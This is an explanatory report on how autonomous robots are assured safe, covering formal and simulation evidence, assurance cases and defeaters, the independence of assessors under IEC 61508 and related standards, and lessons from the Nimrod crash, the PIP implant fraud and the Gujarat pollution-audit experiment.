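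The example supports using hidden tests designed to find failures, since the average over random layouts concealed a situation the vehicle handled badly. It also shows how easily evidence can fail to support a claim. The hazard analysis found a substantial risk to the cargo after about 20 steps in unsafe zones on one mission, but the tests measured the average over all missions. A vehicle that averages 16 steps may well exceed 20 on many missions. The 60.2% success rate is also weak evidence, because a vehicle with a true rate of 59% would reach 60% in a test of 1,000 runs more than a quarter of the time.

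The work is a demonstration in simulation, and the vehicle never reached the deployment stage. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

### Evidence from formal proofs

Formal verification can cover every behaviour of a small program, as in Safe-ROS, but someone has to translate each requirement into logic, run the right tool and add the result to the assurance case. Yan and colleagues automated most of this work. An engineer writes the requirement in a restricted-English template, and software turns it into a logical formula. One of three verification tools then checks the formula against a model of the robot's control software, and the result goes into the assurance case under the claim it supports.

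Researchers tested a method for automatically turning requirements into formulas on control software for four machines: a mail delivery robot, a painting robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. The painting robot charges its paint with high voltage, and a spark could start a fire. One requirement is that the voltage setting must go to zero when the 24-volt supply is off. For requirements that experts had formalised by hand, the automatically generated formulas led to the same verdicts as the experts' formulas.

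Generating the formulas and inserting the results took less than a second. The checks can take longer; one for the mail robot covered 643,972 states and took about 42 seconds for each of eight settings. The slowest step was for a person to fill in a template, which took 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. An expert working by hand would need 3 to 10 minutes to write the formula and one or two more to update the case, so the tools save an expert little time on the first version. The benefit comes when the software changes, because the tools can then repeat every check without anyone rewriting the requirements.

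The models were small, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the models and requirements being correct. The proofs concern control logic that engineers can draw as a state diagram, so they do not apply to a trained network that finds the edges of a box.

Physical tests can contradict evidence from simulation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for grasping space debris, with 20 requirements. Some requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but hardware tests revealed gaps. Software that monitored the running system caught the faults that researchers deliberately introduced.

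### Keeping a case current

An assurance case describes a robot at one moment. The shelving in the warehouse may later change, and the maker may retrain the model. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier can also update a model that the system's owner doesn't control, so the owner can't freeze the version that the case describes.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting the assurance case to the running robot. Each claim would have labels giving the monitor that checks its assumptions, the lowest acceptable confidence (0.95, for example) and the effort needed to produce its evidence again. If a monitor found that an assumption no longer held, the claim would be reopened. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which to repair first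 based on the effort required and each claim's importance to safety.

So far they have built only the part that works before deployment. Their example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. It slows down when a reading passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. A model checker confirmed that the controller for these modes never gets stuck, and a probabilistic tool estimated risks such as entering a forbidden zone. When an engineer edits the list of properties and saves it, a plug-in reruns the probabilistic checks and rebuilds that part of the case. Engineers still have to add the monitoring labels by hand. They leave the monitors, the handling of updates and learned components to future work.

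One of the formulas for this robot shows why a person still has to read the automated evidence. Its stated purpose is to guarantee that a warning-level reading always puts the robot into slow mode, but it requires only that the robot be in slow mode during a warning-level reading at least once. A robot that slowed for the first warning and ignored the next ten would satisfy it. Another check in the same study does require the right speed after every reading.

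The warehouse robot's monitor for unfamiliar input could check boxes as well as people. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes detecting unfamiliar input as crucial to managing change. If the warehouse switched to plastic crates, the monitor would detect the change on the first day, and the maker would reopen its claim about dropped boxes before anyone had reported an accident.

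### How a case fails from the inside

A maker writes an assurance case to support a conclusion it already wants to reach. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, calls confirmation bias a natural concern for this reason. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly late in the process. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example of what can happen when people try only to prove a claim.

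The warehouse fragment has a flaw of this kind. It multiplies the chance of a drop by the share of picks with a worker nearby, which is valid only if the robot is no more likely to drop a box when somebody is near. But the robot slows or stops when somebody is near, and hard braking strains its grip. The 300,000 test picks took place in an empty aisle, so the robot never had to brake for anyone. If braking makes a drop ten times as likely, the conclusion is wrong by a factor of ten, even if every document in the bundle is accurate. Each robot would then drop a box near a worker once in two years instead of once in 20, and the fleet would do so 500 times a year.

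Someone in the company may well have noticed a problem. Suppose a test engineer saw a suction cup slip during an emergency stop, mentioned it at a meeting and swapped the box for another. If nobody wrote it down, her doubt about the grip is lost when she changes jobs. The next team receives a clean record of 300,000 picks and has no reason to question it.

The site can also differ from the test in more ordinary ways. The maker may have tested with new cardboard boxes while the warehouse stocks old ones in plastic wrap, or recorded workers' movements during a quiet week in February. If workers are nearby for 10% of picks in December, the estimate is wrong by another factor of ten.

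### Recording reasons for doubt

Researchers call a reason to doubt part of a case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. If a maker claims that its robot won't drop boxes, a dropped box could rebut the claim. Testing the robot only in an empty aisle would undercut it, because the claim might still be true but the tests don't establish it. *Assurance 2.0* proposes that makers search for defeaters systematically and record both the doubts and the answers in the case, much as they already keep a hazard log. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for doubts about the world outside the system, which a developer cannot control but can monitor.

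Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a form for this. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for a good record of a doubt, and grouped them under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. A card for the warehouse robot might read:

| Question | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What is in doubt? | The claim that the robot drops fewer than one box in 100,000 |
| Why? | The robot never braked hard in the test picks, and a suction cup slipped during an emergency stop |
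| Who raised it? | A test engineer with experience of suction grippers |
| When does it arise? | Whenever the robot stops with a box in its gripper |
| Where? | The gripper, in any aisle that workers use |
| How will the maker respond? | Repeat the picks with stops at random moments, and limit boxes to 10 kilograms until then |
| What risk remains? | Nobody has tested boxes in plastic wrap |
| Status | Open |

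Gohar and colleagues filled in such a card for a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The case relied on the assumption that the sensors would make up for one another's mistakes. The card records that badly calibrated sensors could instead reinforce the same error, and that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, in conditions such as glare near the horizon. The remedy was to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but this was not available on every airframe, so the card stayed open. Gohar and colleagues also complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives engineers nothing to test.

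The evidence for the cards is thin so far. The paper covers two worked examples, the drone and a device made of DNA, and its researchers have not yet studied how other people use the form. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a maker selects or misclassifies doubts to make a case look robust. For example, the warehouse robot's maker could fill in 30 cards about loose cables and faded warning labels, answer them all, and never write the card about braking.

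## What an independent assessor checks

A maker can leave a doubt out of its assurance case. An independent assessor chooses what to examine, asks the engineers about things the documents leave out, and can refuse to approve the robot. The value of the assessment depends partly on how independent the assessor is of the people who built the robot.

### Degrees of independence

IEC 61508 ties the assessor's independence to the safety integrity level (SIL) of the function under assessment. An independent person took no part in the work and has no direct responsibility for it, but may sit in the same department as the people who did it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, by a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, reproduces the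 scale from the current edition:

| Level of the safety function | Minimum | More suitable for novel or complex designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted IEC 61508 for the US mining industry. They list circumstances that call for a more independent assessor, including new technology, a complex design, a team without experience of similar designs, and no service history. Nearly all of these apply to the box-picking robot. Its protective stop needs SIL 2, so a colleague from another project would meet the minimum, but an assessor from a separate department would be better.

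If the maker's risk assessment had concluded that a kneeling worker cannot avoid the arm, the stop would need SIL 3 and the colleague would no longer qualify to assess it. The maker's judgement about the hazard therefore affects who may check that judgement.

*A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), by Intertek, a testing company that sells such assessments, explains that the scale protects against self-confirmation bias and that this protection matters more as the risk rises. Intertek adds that many companies discover too late in a project that their assessor isn't independent enough, often because the assessor has become part of the delivery team.

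Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces guidance from IEC, explains that a large company can use its own safety organisation as the independent organisation if it has separate management and resources. A small company may need an outsider even at the lower levels of independence. For example, a start-up whose 12 engineers have all worked on the robot has no independent person on staff to assess it.

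The third edition of IEC 61508 extends the independence requirements beyond the final judgement. Its new Annex B, which is compulsory for anyone claiming conformity, has separate tables of minimum independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. Verification checks the output of each design step against the requirements for that step, and validation checks the finished system against its safety requirements. IEC also lists more detailed requirements for people's competence among the changes. The machinery standard, IEC 62061, already requires independence in software verification and in validation.

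ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, grades independence from I0 to I3. I1 requires a different person from the one who did the work. I2 requires someone outside the team who doesn't report to the same direct superior. I3 requires someone whose management, resources and authority to release the product are separate from those of the responsible department. For hazards at ASIL D, the highest of the standard's four integrity levels, the functional safety assessment needs I3, which an employee of the same company can still meet.

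UL 4600 separates self-assessment, in which the development team vets its own safety case, from independent assessment. In the first edition, the independent assessor mainly checked that the case was complete and traceable, while the development team judged its technical substance. Safe Autonomy's *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* (2022) reports that the second edition made the independent assessor responsible for both. The assessor may still belong to the same company, provided they are independent of the development team.

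Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, encourages companies to use an outside firm for the assessment, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The assessment doesn't lead to a certificate, and he told the magazine that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". An outside firm is also under some pressure, since the maker pays its fee.

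### Agreeing the scope and reading the hazard analysis

The maker and the assessor first agree which robot version, gripper and warehouse the assessment covers. According to the engineering company ABB, the current edition of IEC 61508 requires a clear definition of this scope, and the assessor must also examine suppliers' claims about their parts. Sammarco and Fries recommend a narrow scope, such as one make and model of mining machine at one mine. If the maker sells the same robot to a second warehouse, the assessor can reuse the earlier results and examine the differences.

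The assessor can learn something from negotiating the boundary. If the maker wants to leave out the charging area, where the robots reverse out of their docks, the assessor will ask why. With that area excluded, every document in the evidence bundle could be accurate and none of them would cover a reversing robot.

IEC 61508 calls for several assessments during the project, although Intertek says the assessment is commonly mistaken for a final audit of finished engineering. Sammarco and Fries recommend a preliminary assessment for SIL 2, and strongly recommend one for SIL 3, while the maker can still change the design cheaply. At that stage the assessor reviews the safety plans, the early risk assessment and the declared SIL. For the warehouse robot, the assessor would ask how the maker decided that a worker could step out of the arm's way.

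The assessor then reads the hazard log, mainly to find hazards it omits. Spending an hour in the warehouse at five in the morning may reveal more of them than rereading the log. For example, an untrained contract cleaner might mop the aisles before the day shift while the robots are already picking. The operating conditions require dry aisles and trained adults, so they would be breached every morning.

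Sammarco and Fries also expect the assessor to question the staff about how they designed the system and managed its safety. An engineer who saw a suction cup slip during an emergency stop but never wrote it down might tell an assessor who asks her directly.

### Tracing requirements to evidence

The assessor picks a hazard, then finds the safety requirement that addresses it, the part of the design that meets the requirement, and the test of that part. Working backwards from the tests is just as useful, because a test that no requirement calls for may reflect an engineer's concern that was never recorded in the hazard log.

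Sammarco and Fries give a checklist of attributes for the assessor to look for in the maker's safety file. It has 27 entries at SIL 1, 40 at SIL 2 and 52 at SIL 3. Even at SIL 1, the assessor must be able to trace requirements to the risk analysis, and test cases to both. The higher levels add items such as branch coverage, which measures how many of a program's branches the tests have exercised.

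The assessor also records the version number of every document. Suppose the brake tests used version 2.3 of the controller software and the maker now ships version 2.6. Each report is correct, but nobody has measured how quickly the robot on sale can stop.

The checklist dates from 2003 and has no entry for training data. Wagner (2026) writes in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* that systematic ways of evaluating whole safety cases have received much less work than ways of building them. Wagner's method compares a case's arguments with those of cases that experts have already reviewed, then rates the evidence separately.

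### Witnessing tests and injecting faults

In Sammarco and Fries's procedure, the assessor selects some of the tests and watches the maker carry them out. A test report gives the result and a short description of the set-up. An assessor who watches the test can also see that the test dummy wears a reflective vest, that technicians swept the floor an hour earlier, or that they discard the first stop of the day as a warm-up.

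Witnessed tests are too few to establish a failure rate. If the robot overran its calculated stopping distance in 2% of stops, there would be a 55% chance that all 30 witnessed stops passed. The assessor has to use the witnessed stops to judge whether the maker's thousands of other stops were fair tests.

Examiners can also disagree about what they see. *Meilenstein autonomer Mobilität*, from TÜV-Verband, the association of German TÜV testing organisations, describes a trial in Berlin in which a research car from the Technical University of Munich drove the same route three times. Three teams of examiners rode along and judged its driving independently, using a new method. The trial was meant to develop the method, not to decide whether to approve the car. Repeating a drive with separate teams is a sensible way to find out how much the verdict depends on the examiners.

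In *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge*, TÜV-Verband and the testing companies DEKRA and SGS argue that a company developing an automated vehicle should not set the criteria for testing it, and that testers must check simulations against physical trials. All three organisations earn money from independent testing, but they have a point about simulation. The warehouse robot's maker could simulate a million stops overnight, and every stopping distance would be too short if the simulated floor had more grip than the real one.

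Engineers inject a fault by breaking something on purpose and watching what the robot does. They might unplug the scanner, feed the controller a frozen distance reading, or crash the computer that runs the gripping model while the arm is moving. Crashing that computer tests whether the factory built the safety controller to be separate from the model, as the maker's wiring diagrams show.

Fault injection can also expose an optimistic calculation. Suppose the stopping function is a single chain with 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours, and the maker claims that its self-tests catch 90% of them, leaving 0.38 undetected. The assessor injects 20 faults and the self-tests miss five. If the 90% figure were right, five or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time. If the true figure were 75%, 0.95 failures per million hours would go undetected, just under the PL d limit of one. The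 test result is a warning rather than a measurement of the true figure, because assessors tend to choose faults that are easy to create, and real faults are not all equally likely.

### Sampling the data

For a learned component, the assessor has to examine the training data directly. The maker's summary may include a statement that people marked the edges of every box in the training pictures, but the assessor can't tell from it how carefully they did so. If 1% of the markings are wrong, a random sample of 300 pictures will contain at least one bad one 95% of the time. The assessor should draw the sample, because a maker asked for 300 typical pictures will probably send good ones.

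The assessor can also search for verification pictures that are nearly identical to training pictures, and ask for the verification set's access records to check whether the developers could open it. Counting the pictures of boxes in plastic wrap takes an afternoon and would reveal a gap in coverage that average scores don't show.

The robot's logs can be more informative than the test report. The bundle for the box-picking robot reports 300,000 picks without a drop. At 100 picks an hour, that took 3,000 hours. A robot in service, at ten encounters an hour, would have met workers about 30,000 times in that period. If the log contains no protective stops, the assessor knows that the aisle was empty and that the test did not cover drops during braking.

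### Findings and verdict

Sammarco and Fries sort shortcomings into missing, insufficient and inappropriate evidence. For the warehouse robot, evidence about wrapped boxes is missing if nobody tested any. Evidence from only 30,000 test picks would be insufficient, because the claim needs 300,000. The 300,000 picks in an empty aisle are inappropriate evidence for a claim about drops near people, and more picks in an empty aisle would not help.

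The report lists the assessors, the scope, the documents they examined, and the safety claims that lack support. It ends with a verdict of acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. If the verdict is anything less than acceptance, the report also lists the actions that would change it to acceptance. A reasonable verdict here might be qualified acceptance, with a limit of 10 kilograms per box until the maker has repeated the picks with stops at random moments.

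Sammarco and Fries strongly recommend annual follow-up assessments for SIL 2 and SIL 3. They also recommend half-yearly assessments for SIL 2, and strongly recommend them for SIL 3. At each visit the assessor reviews how the maker decided on each software change, why it made the change and how it tested the result. A maker that retrains its model monthly makes 12 such changes between annual visits.

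### Three services that share a vocabulary

Testing companies use words such as "certified", "assessed" and "verified" for several different services, and announcements often don't specify which one the customer bought.

| Service | What the assessor examines | In the warehouse | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component certification | One part, for any suitable use | The laser scanner, or the arm without its gripper | Whether the maker chose and mounted the part correctly |
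| Application assessment | The complete system in its place of use | The robot with its gripper, boxes and aisles | Later changes to the robot or the warehouse |
| Process audit | How a company manages safety | The procedure for approving a retrained model | Whether any particular robot is safe |

*Certification*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), notes that a manufacturer can issue a SIL certificate for its own product, so a component's certificate may not come from an outside assessor. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) considers it sensible to assess a component separately, but in addition to assessing the whole system. The component also needs a safety manual with instructions for building it into a larger system.

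IEC notes in the draft third edition that engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that the part gets no final SIL. A "SIL 2 scanner" is therefore one that engineers can use in a SIL 2 function. If the warehouse robot's maker mounts it behind a bumper that hides half the aisle, the function fails even if the scanner is certified. The scope of ISO 10218-1 likewise treats a robot arm as an incomplete machine.

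### Two SGS documents for robot arms

SGS's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) is an ordinary component certificate for six robot arms that carry between 3 and 30 kilograms. SGS, the Swiss testing group whose Finnish subsidiary certified the Mantis arm, issued it to the Chinese company Fairino. The one-page certificate took effect on 2 June 2026.

The certificate lists UL 1740 (a US robot standard), NFPA 79 (a US standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines) and Canada's 2014 robot standard. It doesn't list ISO 10218, so a buyer can't infer that the arms meet that standard's 2025 edition. It also doesn't name a gripper, site or task. It requires the arm to work behind fences if its collaborative functions are off, a condition a buyer could easily overlook. A warehouse that switched those functions off to pick faster could not rely on the certificate in an aisle shared with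 people.

*DOBOT's CR 30H Series Achieves ISO 10218-1:2025 Cybersecurity Compliance* (SGS, 2026) announces a "Verification of Conformity" for a series of collaborative arms. SGS examined threat modelling, access control, communication protocols, protection of settings, ports and software updates. The verification covers only the standard's cybersecurity requirements, so it provides no evidence about how quickly the arm stops or how hard it presses on a person. A buyer who sees SGS's name beside ISO 10218-1:2025 could easily assume that SGS had checked those too.

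SGS also reports that its experts helped DOBOT identify risks and optimise the product's design. Telling a maker about a weakness is part of an assessor's job, but if the same people help choose the remedy, they will later be judging a design that is partly their own.

### What accreditation vouches for

The warehouse robot's maker also needs a way to judge the assessor. Most countries have an accreditation body that checks whether testing and certification organisations are competent and impartial, using a different international standard for each kind of work. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine an item or installation and often rely on professional judgement. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories, such as one that measures stopping distances. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and it bars them from helping to design the products they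 certify.

SGS's certificate for the Fairino arms cites ISO/IEC 17065 and a type of certification scheme in which the certifier keeps checking samples from the factory after issuing the certificate. These checks protect buyers if the maker later switches to cheaper brakes.

An accreditation body approves an organisation and its methods within a stated scope, but does not repeat the organisation's tests on each robot. Sweden's accreditation body, SWEDAC, has accredited the research institute RISE to assess functional safety under IEC 61508, IEC 61511 (for process plants such as refineries) and ISO 26262, among others, according to RISE's *Functional safety assessment*. This accreditation is good evidence that RISE can assess a robot's scanner, controller and brakes. It is much weaker evidence that RISE can assess the learned part of a robot, because none of those three standards sets out how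 to judge a trained vision model.

An accredited assessor would need settled requirements for learned components. TR 5469 sets none, and TS 22440 is unfinished. A laboratory could develop its own method and seek accreditation for it, but a buyer would have to understand the method to judge the value of the accreditation.

Intertek (2026) advises buyers to request the assessment reports behind a certificate and to ask whether the certifier is accredited, and under what scheme. It also says the reports should cover both random hardware failures and systematic failures. For a robot with a learned component, the buyer should ask whether the accreditation covers any assessment of AI.

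### Audits of a safety case

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited Waymo's programme for building and managing the safety case for its driverless cars. Over several months, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, choosing evidence and running the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that the company followed them. They concluded that the programme met ISO 15026-2, the international standard on assurance cases, and a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

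A separate audit covered remote assistance, in which a human agent gives a car extra information about an unusual situation. The auditors spent several days watching the operation in person.

Waymo's announcement describes an audit of processes. It doesn't mention TÜV SÜD testing a car or judging whether the claims in the safety case are true. The standard also limits what the audit can show, because ISO 15026-2, at least in its 2011 edition, sets no requirements for the quality of a case's contents. The box-picking robot's case could pass an audit like this with the flaw about braking still in it, as long as staff had created, reviewed and approved each claim according to procedure.

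Regulators have to check how vehicles behave on the road. In November 2026, US regulators were investigating whether a Waymo software fix had worked, after reports that its robotaxis were still illegally passing stopped school buses. The investigation covered nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). An audit of how Waymo manages its safety case could not have shown whether the fix worked.

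The main argument for process audits is that learned software changes too often for anyone outside the company to assess every version. If the warehouse robot's maker retrains its model monthly, an assessment of the March model is weak evidence about the April one, but a sound procedure for approving new models applies to both. Einride (2026), a Swedish company that runs autonomous lorries, gave a similar reason when it hired TÜV SÜD to assess its safety management system, which covers how it evaluates changes to its technology. Like the box-picking robot, its lorries combine learned navigation with a separate rule-based safety checker.

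An assessor can also examine the substance of a safety case more closely. Edge Case, an American safety company, spent three months in early 2026 reviewing the safety case of Aurora, which operates driverless lorries. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It concluded that hard facts supported Aurora's claims. The announcement doesn't say how large the sample was, which greatly affects the chance of finding poorly supported claims. If ten of a case's 500 claims had poor support, a random sample of 25 would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

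Edge Case also disclosed that Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, and stated that he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. Edge Case probably still counts as an independent organisation under the IEC 61508 definition, because it has its own management and resources. But the arrangement is unlikely to reassure people who distrust driverless lorries, and reassuring them was one of the review's stated purposes.

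### Why the maker stays responsible

The maker remains responsible for the robot's safety, whichever of these services the assessor provides. Sammarco and Fries leave the maker to resolve every action item. An assessor who designed the remedy would have to judge their own work at the next visit, and so would no longer be independent.

SGS's certificate notes limits on SGS's liability. IEC states that it does not attest conformity itself and is not responsible for the services of certification bodies. The 61508 Association (2023) publishes guidance for CASS, a British scheme for assessing compliance with IEC 61508. According to the guidance, inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, are not committed to accepting a CASS assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe.

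Buying certified parts doesn't shift the responsibility either. UL (2023) notes that companies that integrate parts into an autonomous product must confirm their suppliers' safety arguments. The maker of the warehouse robot has to check that its stopping calculation uses the scanner's certified response time.

The maker controls the robot, while the assessor sees it only occasionally. The maker decides how fast the arm moves, which customers get the robot and when to retrain the model. If the maker retrains the gripping model a week after the assessor approves the robot, the assessor may not find out until the next annual visit.

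## Evidence on whether outside assessment finds what makers miss

No trial seems to have compared injuries from robots that had an outside assessment with injuries from robots that did not. The direct evidence for robots comes from a few small demonstrations. In Imrie and colleagues' simulation, a separate verification team found a weakness that the developers had missed, but both teams belonged to one research project. Farrell and colleagues describe hardware tests of a space-debris robot. These are a little closer to the real situation because the researchers were checking an existing system, but they checked only one robot and had nothing to compare it with. Farrell and colleagues say that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

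Outside assessment is better documented in other fields. An inquiry examined in detail how outside checks failed on an RAF aircraft, and several courts did the same for a brand of breast implant. Such cases show how checks can fail but not how often, because assessments that work don't lead to inquiries. An experiment with pollution auditors in India did measure how often checks failed.

### The Nimrod safety case

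On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the two-year official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

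BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how all three organisations missed the hazard.

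BAE's engineers did list the hot pipe, as Hazard H73, but they never properly assessed it and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". They left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team, which had not read BAE's reports carefully, later rated H73 as "Tolerable".

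QinetiQ should have caught this. Haddon-Cave found that it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. He complained, according to The Independent, that QinetiQ had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience".

An adviser who had opened the reports would not have needed to know much about fuel systems to see that the reports were unfinished. Because 40% of the hazards were open, checking ten at random would have given a more than 99% chance of finding at least one open hazard, which would have been reason enough to look at the rest.

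QinetiQ was a separate company with its own management, so it would probably have met the strictest definition of independence in IEC 61508, but it did so little checking that its independence was not enough. Haddon-Cave also blames a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ, the customer and the manufacturer could all share that assumption despite being separate organisations.

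Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident was made with hindsight, but it's convincing because the hazard was already on the list. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write military safety cases themselves rather than bring in more outsiders, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write its case and very few there knew it existed. But he also wanted safety regulators and auditors to be thoroughly independent.

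The Nimrod Review criticised auditors for examining the process behind a safety case and neglecting its substance. A witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had also said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An audit of that kind would have confirmed that the Nimrod safety case had a contract, a plan, an independent adviser and a signature, without testing whether its analysis was sound.

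### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone gel breast implants. EU law required a notified body to approve them, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company separate from TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design file, and inspect PIP periodically. The law allowed it to make unannounced visits and run tests but did not generally require it to.

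From October 2002 until March 2010, PIP filled many of its implants with a different gel from the one in the approved file. The substitution ended when inspectors from the French medical products regulator discovered it during a two-day visit to the company. TÜV Rheinland had approved the implant's design in 2004 and had renewed its approval of PIP's quality system three times during the substitution or just before it, most recently in 2007.

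PIP's purchasing records contained evidence that it was using unapproved gel in its implants, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. PIP's staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's database but did not falsify the entries for the approved gel. Those entries showed a sharp fall in purchases from 2002 and none in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department between November 2004 and February 2009 and did not act on the mismatch.

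The lower court had identified two other ways to uncover the fraud. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have exposed it. The auditors could also have asked the supplier of the approved gel how much it had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland had a serious defence. It argued that comparing purchases with output was complicated, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of raw materials and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that nothing had prompted a closer look, because PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and maintains that its role was to verify procedures,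 not to test finished products.

French courts disagreed for a decade about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable in the breast implant case. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, which meant that hundreds of women would have to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

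In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records. But if they have evidence that a device may not comply, they must take all the steps needed to do their job. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) suggested that the ruling might have increased uncertainty, because each country's courts would apply their own rules on liability.

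Two French appeal courts then reached different results in 2021. The Aix-en-Provence court upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not establish that they had the certified model. The court awarded the successful claimants €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Three months later, the Paris court rejected many other claims against the company, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

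In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault, ruling that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that the notified body had to investigate. But it cancelled the damages, because the Aix court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, more than a year before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have revealed it. An appeal court in Lyon had to reconsider the damages.

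The PIP case is evidence both for and against outside inspection, since an outside regulator found the gel. Whatever prompted the inspection, the regulator's inspectors established what was in the implants, while TÜV Rheinland had concentrated on PIP's procedures. An assessor of the box-picking robot could make a similar check in an afternoon. If the maker has shipped 400 robots and its accounts show only 250 certified laser scanners, then 150 robots contain something else or the accounts are wrong.

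### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. In the experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 473 factories took part. About half kept the existing system, in which the factory chose and paid its auditor. The others had a new system for two years:

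- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more and the least accurate earned less.

The old audit system was largely a sham. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

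| Share of readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for soot and dust, while repeat measurements put the share at 59%. For all pollutants together, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some false reports remained, as the 39% in the table shows.

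Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

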